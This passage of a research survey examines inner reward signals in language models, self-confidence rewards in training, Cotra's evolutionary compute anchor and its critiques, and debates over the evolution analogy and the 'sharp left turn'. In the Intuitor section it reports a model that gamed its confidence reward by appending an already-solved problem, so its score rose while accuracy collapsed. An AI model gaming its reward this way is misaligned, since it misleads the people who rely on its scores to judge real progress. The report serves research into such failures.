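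Similar claims have needed revision. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested a report that a few neurons indicate when a model is making things up. No single neuron was predictive in every domain, though some remained predictive across datasets and across the two models tested. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) audited neuroscience parallels in 17 language models and found that most of the parallels depended on how the researchers measured them. The one that held in every model was a map of the world, from which a simple probe could read the latitude and longitude of cities.

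### Applying the four tests

The value coordinates at least modestly pass the readout test. They partly pass the steering test, because silencing them changes what the model writes. A better test would artificially raise the forecast and check for a specific effect, such as the model persisting with a bad approach. Xu and colleagues describe targeted steering as a natural next step.

No evidence yet shows that these signals pass the teaching test. In GRPO, the scores of the checked answers determine how much training raises or lowers each token's probability, and the formula doesn't include any internal forecast. The value coordinates can influence training only indirectly, by affecting what the model writes.

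A language model can also learn within a single long answer by using its context as memory, much as meta-reinforcement learning networks do with their weights frozen. A dip in coordinate 1517 might make the model avoid a failed approach for the rest of the solution, in which case the dip would act as a teaching signal. To test this, an experimenter could push the coordinate down after a few harmless steps of one kind, stop interfering, and count how often the model uses that kind of step later. Silencing the coordinates throughout the answer cannot show whether a dip has this later effect.

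The persistence test is also inconclusive. With fixed weights, the forecast persists, but so would any frozen value estimate. Xu and colleagues expect that the probes may need refreshing after further training changes the model's behavior, which fits a forecast better than a reward.

### The signals predate reward training

The models in the silencing experiments had gone through reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards, which could have produced the value coordinates. To check, Xu and colleagues trained probes on the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two models that other developers had made from it with different reward-training procedures. They then compared the top 1 percent of coordinates in each.

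The base model shared about 44 percent of its top coordinates with one reward-trained model and 45 percent with the other, and the two reward-trained models shared about 38 percent with each other. Random choice would give about 1 percent. Much of the signal's location was therefore fixed before either model received a reward for a right answer. It is harder to tell how much reward training changed that location, because the comparison lacks a baseline for the overlap between two probes trained separately on the same model. If that overlap were also only 45 percent, reward training might not have moved the signal at all.

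*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) supports the view that reward-like signals are common in language models. It mainly concerns models that reason in hidden states instead of words, but it also reports that classifiers could detect reward signals in the internal states of general models, including OLMo, Llama and Mistral.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* makes a more direct comparison. The researchers trained several language models to move through mazes made of emoji with little emotional meaning, rewarding one office item and punishing another. They extracted one pattern of internal activity for rewarded moves and one for punished moves, and found that the two pointed in nearly opposite directions.

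Adding the punishment pattern to the model's activity during unrelated tasks made it describe itself more negatively, refuse more often, express more uncertainty and backtrack needlessly more often. The reward pattern had the opposite effects. Swapping which emoji earned the reward gave similar results, so the effects did not come from the emoji themselves. The patterns also distinguished right from wrong answers to mathematics questions.

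The same patterns had the same effects in models that had never seen a maze. The effects also largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. They conclude that reward training used an existing representation of how well things are going.

Pretraining on text is the most likely source of these signals. People write down failed proofs, apologies, debugging sessions and successful solutions, and what comes next depends on how things are going. After a mistake in a worked solution, for example, "wait" becomes more likely, so a network that tracks progress will predict the next token better. This explanation is a plausible inference, and testing it would require changing the training text, for example by pretraining one model without accounts of success and failure. If it is right, language models learned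 these signals from text by people, who already had inner rewards, so they are weak evidence of what a network trained only on wins and losses would develop.

### Prediction errors from next-token training

Value coordinates predict the result of the model's own writing. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) instead examines what happens when a model learns a small game from its prompt. The model was Llama 3 70B, which the paper describes as trained only to predict the next token.

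In the game, the model first chooses left or right, which leads to one of two states but earns no reward. A second choice then brings a reward. The prompt listed all earlier choices and rewards. Over 30 rounds, the first seven of which were random, the model did clearly better than chance and often found the best choices. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters did not improve. Q-learning described the larger model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards.

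Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe each of the model's hidden states as a combination of a few features. This helps because a single coordinate of a hidden state may respond to several unrelated things. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of a Q-learning agent, and its activation jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards. Switching off this feature made the model play worse and less like a Q-learning agent, but its play did not become less like the agent's when the researchers switched off the feature least related to prediction error.

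In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5 by 5 grid. Its predictions were less accurate when the researchers replaced the rewards in the prompt with random ones. In this task they found features with correlations of at least 0.75, and switching off four of them noticeably reduced accuracy.

This comes closer to passing the teaching test than the value coordinates do, because the researchers intervened while the model was learning, and setting the feature to a negative number also disrupted the model's later representations of value. But they intervened before every choice, so they may have impaired the model's choices rather than its learning. A cleaner test would alter the feature only when a reward arrives. The rewards were also numbers in the prompt, so the model, like the bandit networks, was learning from a score that the experimenters supplied.

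A third task contained no rewards. The model read a random walk among 15 named points, arranged in three tightly linked groups, and had to predict the next point. After about 100 steps, its predictions were nearly as good as possible. Some of its features closely matched the prediction errors of a method that learns which points tend to follow which. So prediction errors in a language model are not by themselves evidence of an inner reward.

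### Reading a reward out of word probabilities

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. They calculate the reward from the model's own output, so they don't need a probe.

The model gives each possible next token $a$ a score $f(s,a)$, where $s$ is the text so far, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{f(s,a)}$. In a variant of reinforcement learning that also pays an agent for keeping its choices varied, the best policy has exactly this form, with the value of each action in place of the score. *LC-ERD* (2026) sets out the argument in detail. If the scores are treated as values, the prediction-error equation can be run backwards to find the reward that would make them correct:

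$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \gamma\, V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \log \sum_{a'} e^{f(s',a')}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$. Li and colleagues prove that this reward is equivalent to one learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behavior, in this case that of the people who wrote the training text.

The mathematics is less surprising than the claim. With no discounting and a value of zero after the last token, the $V$ terms cancel when the rewards of all the tokens in an answer are added together. What remains is

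$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \log P(\text{answer}) + V(s_0)$$

$V(s_0)$ depends only on the question, so it is the same for every answer. If one answer has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, the first gets 1.79 more reward, because $\log 0.6 - \log 0.1 = 1.79$. Without discounting, the reward ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them. Discounting changes the ranking somewhat, but the reward is still a restatement of the same probabilities.

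The calculation would also work for a network with random weights, since any set of scores is optimal for some reward. It is therefore not evidence that the model computes a reward while it runs, or that it learns from one. *LC-ERD* overstates the result when it concludes that pretraining "implicitly constructs a reward function", unless this means only that an outsider can construct one from the trained model.

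A reward derived this way can still be useful if likely text tends to be good text. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* examines reward models that are trained on people's preferences and score an answer by its probability. They generalize worse than nearly identical models with a separate output for reward, because they rely more on superficial details of wording. Xu and colleagues used a related score in their paragraph-by-paragraph search, comparing token probabilities before and after reward training. It reached 63.5 percent, slightly worse than choosing at random.

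### Training a model on its own confidence

An internal estimate can become a reward if engineers connect it to the training algorithm. Zhao and colleagues did this with Intuitor, which replaces the right-or-wrong score in GRPO with the model's confidence in its own answer. They measure confidence by how far the model's probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

$$u = -\frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\; p_i(j)\big)$$

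$\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all $|\mathcal{V}|$ possible tokens, $n$ is the length of the answer and $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. With only four possible tokens, equal probabilities give a confidence of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving the training algorithm any correct answers, and compared the result with models trained with other rewards.

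| Reward during training | School math (%) | MATH500 (%) | Writing code (%) | Predicting what code outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Right or wrong | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| The model's own confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for confidence worked nearly as well in mathematics as rewarding it for matching the answer key, and better in programming, although all the training problems were mathematical. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning improved when models were rewarded for less uncertain output. Some of the improvement probably comes from tidier writing. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on school mathematics, but before training it had answered chat-style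 questions with repetitive nonsense. Training seems mostly to have brought out abilities the model already had.

In this arrangement, confidence does cause learning without an outer reward for correct answers. But Zhao and colleagues chose the signal, wrote its formula and connected it to an algorithm outside the network. Only the relationship between confidence and correctness arose without design. The result is close to a designed reward module that relies on what the model learned in pretraining.

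Confidence is a useful reward only while it correlates with correctness, and nothing in the training maintains that correlation. When Zhao and colleagues calculated confidence with a fixed copy of the original model, the model being trained began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates. This raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. Calculating confidence with the current model prevented this in their runs.

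That safeguard may not last. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) points out that this kind of confidence does not depend on correctness, so training on it can strengthen mistaken reasoning. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that average confidence can keep rising with continued training while accuracy falls. Their alternative compares confidence across several stretches of each answer and across competing answers, and gives a positive reward only when both comparisons support it. On one small mathematics model, it finished 4.71 percentage points above Intuitor's best checkpoint. A model trained only on its own confidence never receives the results that would correct an ordinary value estimate.

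## What emergence costs in computation

To judge an inner reward, an outer loop has to let an agent learn from it and then see how well the agent does. For the next candidate it has to start again with a new agent, so the costs multiply:

$$C = N \times M \times T \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $M$ is the number of lifetimes each candidate gets, $T$ is the number of steps in a lifetime and $c$ is the computation per step. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

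In the hungry-thirsty search, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers, in lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Giving each function one life takes 3,240 × 75,000 = 243 million steps for one placement of the food and water and one setting of the learning algorithm. The food and water can occupy two of the four corners in 12 ways, so one life per function in each placement takes 2.9 billion steps. Trying ten settings of the learning algorithm as well would take 29 billion.

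The steps themselves cost almost nothing, because the agent only looks up and corrects entries in a table. At 50 FLOP per step, 29 billion steps come to about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, which is a few minutes' work for a laptop. The trouble starts when the reward has more numbers in it. Trying 3,240 combinations of four numbers amounts to about 7.5 values for each. At that resolution the search grows like this:

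| Numbers in the reward | Candidates | Steps, with one life of 75,000 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 4.3 million |
| 4 | 3,240 | 243 million |
| 8 | 10.5 million | 790 billion |
| 13 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁸⁷ | 4 × 10⁹² |

Each Capture the Flag table has only 13 numbers, but trying every combination is already impractical, so the search has to use the results of earlier candidates to choose later ones. The simplest way is to nudge each number up and down and see which direction helps. This takes two lifetimes per number, or 26 for a Capture the Flag table and 2,000 for a reward with a thousand numbers. A meta-gradient covers every number at once and takes perhaps a few times as much computation as ordinary learning.

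The number of lifetimes per candidate matters because luck affects the results. Suppose two rewards each train an agent, and one agent would beat the other 55 percent of the time. Over $n$ games, chance typically moves the winning share by about $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, so the better agent's 5-point margin above an even split is twice the size of the noise only after about 400 games. An agent that wins 70 percent of the time reaches that point after 25. The 70 percent threshold that Jaderberg and colleagues set for copying an agent therefore takes fewer games to check, but small improvements don't lead to copying until they add up. Two agents trained on the same reward can also turn out differently, so a careful comparison needs several lifetimes per reward as well as many games.

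### What the experiments cost

Researchers report costs in different units, and few of them give a total in FLOP.

| Experiment | What the outer loop searched | Reported scale | Steps taken by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (Wang and colleagues) | Weights of a recurrent network | 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls | 2 million per training setting |
| Hungry-thirsty (Singh and colleagues) | Four reward values | 3,240 candidates, 75,000 steps each | 243 million per environment |
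| Boxes (Singh and colleagues) | Rewards based on hunger and the boxes | 54,000 candidates, 20,000 steps each | 1.1 billion per environment |
| Food and effort (Kanagawa and Doya) | Two reward weights | About 10 million steps per run | 10 million times the population size |
| Capture the Flag (Jaderberg and colleagues) | 13 reward values and other settings | 30 agents, about 450,000 games each | 61 billion |
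| Readable losses (Co-Reyes and Miao) | Formulas for the learning rule | About 300 agents, 20,000 to 50,000 mutations | About three days on ordinary processors |
| Disco57 (Oh and colleagues) | A learning-rule network | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | Not comparable |
| Disco103 (Oh and colleagues) | A learning-rule network | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours | Not comparable |

The entry that used the least computation is the one where an inner loop emerged without anyone designing it. But counting all 100 training settings that Wang and colleagues tried brings the total to about 200 million pulls, close to the computation used in the hungry-thirsty search. Their training produced a learning procedure rather than a rating of events.

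Each Capture the Flag agent made about two billion decisions, equal to more than four years of continuous play. When an agent's reward table changed, the agent kept its skills and could change again after 1,000 games, which allowed up to 450 rounds of changes over 450,000 games of training. Restarting every agent for each round and training it for the full 450,000 games would have taken up to 450 times as many steps, or about 2.7 × 10¹³ in total. Nobody has run that slower version, so the saving is an estimate, and the slower search might have found better rewards.

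Co-Reyes and Miao saved computation by making each lifetime shorter and less demanding. Their training tasks were so simple that they needed no specialized chips. DiscoRL used a version of Google's machine-learning chips, TPUs, whose cores can each perform at most about 6 × 10¹³ operations per second. If the chips had run at full speed throughout, Disco57 would have used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and Disco103 about 2.7 × 10²². The true numbers must be lower because chips never run at full speed for days on end. Both were still large searches for the field, and neither produced an inner reward.

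Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) avoided the double loop of evolution and learning in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. They considered simulating both to be extremely computationally demanding, partly because evolution has to keep realigning the reward with fitness as the agents and their world change. They therefore designed a reward that matches evolutionary fitness and trained agents on it through learning alone. This is a sensible way to get capable agents with less computation, but it removes the search from which an inner reward could emerge, since agents that receive fitness as their reward don't need one.

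An outer loop can save computation overall if enough later agents use what it finds. In the experiment by Midler and Vazquez, 4,000 generations of selection saved each later network 1,449 rounds of training. If each generation had trained 100 networks for ten rounds, the search would have used four million rounds, and about 2,760 later networks would be needed to save that many. Animals easily meet this condition because a species can use the same reward system for millions of years. A developer who wants a single good chess program usually does better to use the computation to train it directly on chess.

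### What evolution spent

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced inner rewards from scratch, so its total computation is a reasonable reference point. The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used evolution as one of six comparisons to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

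Cotra's estimate multiplies the time since neurons appeared by the computation all animal brains perform per second. The time is around 600 million years, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. To estimate the computation, she compares the smallest animals with the largest-brained ones. There may be 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra assumes about 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm. For 10²¹ worms, that makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

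Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each add up to 7 × 10²⁴, which is slightly less than the worms. People have also been this numerous only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been abundant all along. Cotra therefore treats the worms' figure as typical of the whole period:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This fits the formula for two loops. If an average life lasted 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, the total corresponds to 10³¹ lifetimes at 10¹⁰ FLOP each. Simulating a single worm's life takes very little computation, and nearly all of the total comes from the number of lives.

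Cotra says she spent less time on this estimate than on her others, and she considers the computation it implies for a trained system uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). She gives a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would require about as much computation as the evolutionary estimate, and another 10 percent chance that it would require more.

### What the estimate leaves out

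The figure counts only the activity of neurons. Cotra notes that it excludes whatever came before true neurons, and that simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She left out ways she knew of to improve on natural selection, which would have lowered her estimate, partly to compensate for these omissions.

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) points out a larger omission. Rerunning evolution would require computing the world that neurons respond to, as well as the neurons. Even the Go program AlphaGo needed a simulated board to play on. Sempere does not know how detailed the world must be, but he suggests a range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, to a whole planet simulated as finely as weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere. He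 mentions a weather computer that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Running one world for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Minecraft and 6 × 10³² for the weather computer, both negligible next to the total of 10⁴¹. But one Minecraft world could not hold 10²¹ worms. Cotra estimates 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's nervous system. At ten updates a second, a worm's body and surroundings would take more computation than its neurons if each update needed more than 1,000 operations. Physical simulations usually need much more than that, so the objection is stronger than the Minecraft comparison suggests. If each animal's surroundings took 10⁷ FLOP per second, the total would be 10⁴⁴.

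The estimate may also be too low because of a selection effect. Anyone asking how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Life may have started on a million similar planets and produced intelligence on just one, in which case 10⁴¹ FLOP is the computation a lucky run requires. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of success, repeating runs until one succeeds takes an average of 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

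One long run might take less computation than many short ones. Nobody knows how many very unlikely steps there were, but if success depends on three in a row, the chance of completing them grows with the cube of the time available, at least while that chance is small. A run 100 times as long is then a million times as likely to succeed, and it uses 10⁴³ FLOP, compared with 10⁴⁷ for the many short runs.

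Inner rewards may have been one of those steps. Mammals may all have inherited them from one ancestor, so showing that they evolve easily would require evidence that they arose independently in other animals, such as octopuses or insects.

Ahuja and Schmidt collect these and other criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They also estimate how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could have powered. An earlier version of this estimate, by Ege Erdil, assumed the smallest amount of energy that physics allows per operation. Ahuja and Schmidt instead use the rates at which a human brain or a whole human body turns energy into computation.

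| Method | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Energy, at the efficiency of the human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy, at the efficiency of the human brain (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| All neurons in history (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy, at the physical limit (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| All neurons, corrected for the selection effect (Erdil) | Up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Every molecule on Earth (a blogger, meanderingmoose) | 10⁶⁰ |

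Two different methods give results close to 10⁴¹, which is mildly reassuring, but the energy method depends on its own uncertain assumption about how much energy went into anything like computation. All the sunlight that reached Earth in 10¹⁶ seconds, converted at the brain's efficiency, would power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so an answer near 10⁴¹ has to count only about a millionth of that sunlight. The energy method also limits only the computation that animals did, and a computer simulating those animals and their world might need far more. Ahuja and Schmidt call their report a draft, and they gave up on Sempere's question after about twenty hours of trying to estimate how much computation an environment would need.

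The highest estimates seem irrelevant to inner rewards. A reward for eating evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's flat world of discs, so an inner reward can be useful in a world without realistic molecules, although richer rewards may require a richer world.

### The distance from current training runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, lists the language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers usually keep such numbers secret, so larger runs may exist. The newest disclosure suggests that many leading models used less. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic's largest models may have used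 more.

Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the Grok 4 figure. Computation in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 20 years, or between 18 and 24 years with Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold growth.

Growth that fast probably cannot continue for so long, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. On its November dashboard, Epoch AI (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Training runs can grow faster than total capacity for a while by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer, but both have limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations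 reach their limits* attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

| If training computation grew as fast as | Growth per year | Years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs since 2020 | 5-fold | 20 |
| The total capacity of AI chips since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 28 |
| The computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 36 |

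Even the last row assumes more than three decades of exponential growth. Cotra estimates that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, cost around $1 million for 10²³ FLOP. At that price, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost $10²⁴, or roughly ten billion years of the world's economic output. Nearly all of the growth would therefore have to come from cheaper computing, and chips may reach physical limits before computing becomes cheap enough.

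Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, while growth in hardware makes more computation available. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes many recent gains in capability to algorithms and not just to more computation. It is unknown whether such progress also reduces the computation needed to search for inner rewards, because nobody has tracked that amount over time.

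### Why an inner reward might cost far less

Evolution's total computation is closer to an upper bound on the computation needed to produce an inner reward than to a forecast, because natural selection used computation very wastefully and most of what it did had nothing to do with reward. The bound isn't strict, since the total leaves out the environment and is subject to a selection effect.

Evolution was inefficient because each life contributed so little to the genome. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, so the estimate of 10³¹ lifetimes means more than 10²¹ lives per bit. This figure exaggerates the inefficiency, because nearly all of those animals belonged to lineages that never led to people and were shaping other genomes. Still, survival and reproduction reveal very little about which of an animal's genes helped. Cotra also points out that the environment's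 food supply limits the number of animals, and that luck often decides which of them breed. An experimenter could use smaller populations and fairer tests. These changes seem very likely to reduce the computation needed, but she does not measure by how much.

Gradient descent wastes much less computation than evolution because it gives every weight its own correction at every update. This advantage is well established for ordinary learning. AlphaStar used 10²³ FLOP, about as much as evolution used in a hundredth of a second at Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Programs trained with gradients have also matched many abilities that animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, such as recognizing objects. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite, would give the evolutionary estimate a weight of 3 percent instead of Cotra's 10 percent because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

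Gradients may not save as much computation in the outer loop as in the inner loop. Meta-gradients become unreliable over thousands of updates, a problem that selection avoids by comparing only final results. Meta-gradients clearly work in small worlds, but nobody has measured how their advantage over selection changes as agents get larger and lifetimes get longer.

Cotra's own method for gradient-trained networks suggests how large the saving could be. It multiplies the computation a system performs per second by the time needed to see whether a change has helped, and by the number of such trials:

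$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation per second of the system's experience, $H$ is the length of one trial in seconds, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K$ and $\alpha$ describe how the number of trials grows with the number of parameters. This is the two-loop formula again, with trials in place of lifetimes and a gradient-guided search. When the outer loop improves a learner, each trial has to last long enough for the learner to learn something.

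Cotra applies a simple version to a mouse-sized system that can learn a new video game in an hour. She supposes that the outer loop has to set as many parameters as there are bytes in a mouse's genome, 7.5 × 10⁸, and that each parameter requires one trial. At 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total is

$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 7.5 \times 10^{8} = 2.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Cotra considered the estimate too low, because no model in 2020 could learn complex new games that quickly despite several attempts. The same rule gives about 10³³ FLOP for a system that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs five years per trial. This is two million times the largest known training run, a level that training compute would reach in about nine years if it grew fivefold each year. The difference between 10³³ and 10⁴¹ comes from assuming that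 a gradient can replace selection with one trial per parameter, and nobody has tested that assumption on a search over whole lifetimes.

A designer can also supply the reward module and the learning algorithm, so that the search only has to find what to reward. The reduction in computation has been measured in this case, since Kanagawa and Doya's populations needed only about ten million steps to find a strong reward for food. But the reduction comes from building in most of what evolution had to invent, so we can infer little from it about how much computation an undesigned inner reward would need.

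Evolution also wasn't directed at producing reward systems, so its total includes the evolution of eyes, limbs, immune systems and language, along with everything that happened after reward systems appeared. Subtracting the later part doesn't reduce the total much. If reward systems date from the shared ancestor of rodents and primates, about 90 million years ago, then roughly 510 of the 600 million years, and 85 percent of the computation, came before them. They may be far older, but even if they appeared 60 million years in, the total up to then would still be 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Aiming at reward systems directly would reduce the total more, but by how much is a guess.

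More computation helps only if the outer reward favors an agent that keeps learning. The bandit networks needed an inner loop to do well, but a chess program faces the same rules in every game, so more training can keep improving its moves. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP might produce an extremely strong chess player that learns nothing while it plays.

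## Whether AI training resembles evolution, and whether the two rewards would agree

Natural selection produced animals with inner rewards, but AI training will do the same only if it resembles evolution in the relevant ways. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether training has evolution's two loops, and about whether a system that acquired its own reward would pursue what its designers were scoring.

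### Who writes the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, accepts part of the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a machine that can learn to do whatever people can. Byrnes rejects the idea that an automated search will do the main design work and produce a learning algorithm its programmers don't understand. He compares the genome to the programmers' code, an animal's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult animal to the trained program. Engineers then take the place of evolution and write both the learning algorithm and the reward function, so no inner reward has to emerge.

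Byrnes argues that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few general principles. When he wrote this in 2021, he knew of no leading learning algorithm found by search. DiscoRL is a later exception, but it still fits his broader picture because its designers supplied the reward and much of the agents' structure.

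Time is another obstacle. If each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch, Byrnes expects early versions to need weeks or months per run. At one month each, ten years allow 120 runs in sequence. If each run shows only whether the last change helped, the search gains 120 bits of information, while the human genome holds about 6 billion bits. Picking the best of 1,000 parallel runs each month would give about ten bits a month, or 1,200 in all. That could be enough to tune a learning algorithm, but hardly enough to invent one. Gradients could provide more information per run if they stayed reliable over such long lifetimes.

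The search could instead start each candidate with knowledge, as pretraining does for a language model. But the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn. For example, a system that must answer questions about a biology textbook can learn from the book during the test, or it can already know biology. This problem did not arise in evolution because a genome of under a gigabyte cannot hold what an adult knows.

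Byrnes also objects that such a project would have to solve the same problem twice. The programmers already have an algorithm that can build up understanding, since they used it to train the network. The network would need a second one, working on principles nobody understands, even though the programmers could leave the first running. The second algorithm would probably also be slow. To sort a list, for example, a network has to multiply matrices, while ordinary code can use the chip's own instructions.

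This objection is strongest against a hidden learner that can match the outer algorithm, but an inner reward doesn't require such a learner. The bandit networks contain a second learning procedure that handles only one family of tasks, and it emerged because the outer algorithm couldn't adjust their weights during an episode. Byrnes grants that GPT-3 learns in a sense as it processes text, but he doubts that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

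An unfinished 2025 essay, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, gives a more mechanical reason to doubt the analogy. Learning requires repeating a step many times. A gene can act repeatedly during a lifetime, so a single mutation might add a structure that keeps adjusting the brain. A transformer uses each weight only once per pass, so it can repeat a step only if several layers contain copies of it, and the essay argues that gradient descent is unlikely to produce those copies. The author abandoned this argument after finding a paper in which simplified transformers had learned a form of gradient descent, but later decided that the example was too artificial to refute the argument.

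The essay exempts recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every step. Much the same exemption should apply to language models, which run the same weights for each token and can use what they have already written as input. Generating a long answer therefore involves a loop, even though a single pass does not.

### Evolution discards what each animal learns

Quintin Pope's objection, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), concerns what survives from one round of the outer loop to the next. He was responding to the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly jump ahead while the good behavior instilled by training fails to keep up. People who expect this often point to how quickly human abilities grew once culture took off.

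Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. This learning is lost when the person dies, while selection makes one small change to the species' genes each generation. If culture passed on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. In Pope's view, human abilities grew rapidly because culture prevented so much of this loss.

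AI developers mostly avoid such waste because they apply each training update to the same network and keep the result. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

Pope is writing about the growth of abilities, but his argument also helps explain why inner rewards evolved. Genes cannot carry most of what a parent has learned, so selection had to favor whatever made the young learn well. Ackley and Littman's simulations fit this account, since the reward for approaching food seemed to matter less once the agents had inherited the behavior itself.

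Some AI training does discard what the learner has learned. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reset their bandit network's memory before every episode, and Zheng and colleagues started each lifetime with a new policy, keeping only the reward network. Both methods have evolution's two loops, but at a much smaller scale. The bandit network made 100 choices between resets, compared with Pope's figure of 1.2 billion updates.

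Language models that reason at length are a less clear case. A model may write thousands of tokens before a score changes its weights, and its context disappears when the answer ends. But the training algorithm can adjust the probability of every token the model wrote, whereas natural selection cannot copy an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its general knowledge from one answer to the next, so it doesn't begin each answer with as little knowledge as a newborn animal.

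*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's essay misleading about evolution. Humans are not the only animals that learn from each other, since many young songbirds learn their songs from adults. This complicates Pope's explanation of the human takeoff, although songbirds don't pass on most of what they know.

Byrnes has also tried to defend part of the comparison. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* recounts his thought experiment, in which a designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years. In this version, it hardly matters how Ev designed them. The humans keep learning with nobody there to correct them, and a machine could be in the same position if it learned by itself for long enough.

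A comment under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that language models basically lack the ability to keep learning on their own. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and AlphaZero improved for as long as it trained. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers gives language models some of this ability, but in ordinary training developers decide when to run it.

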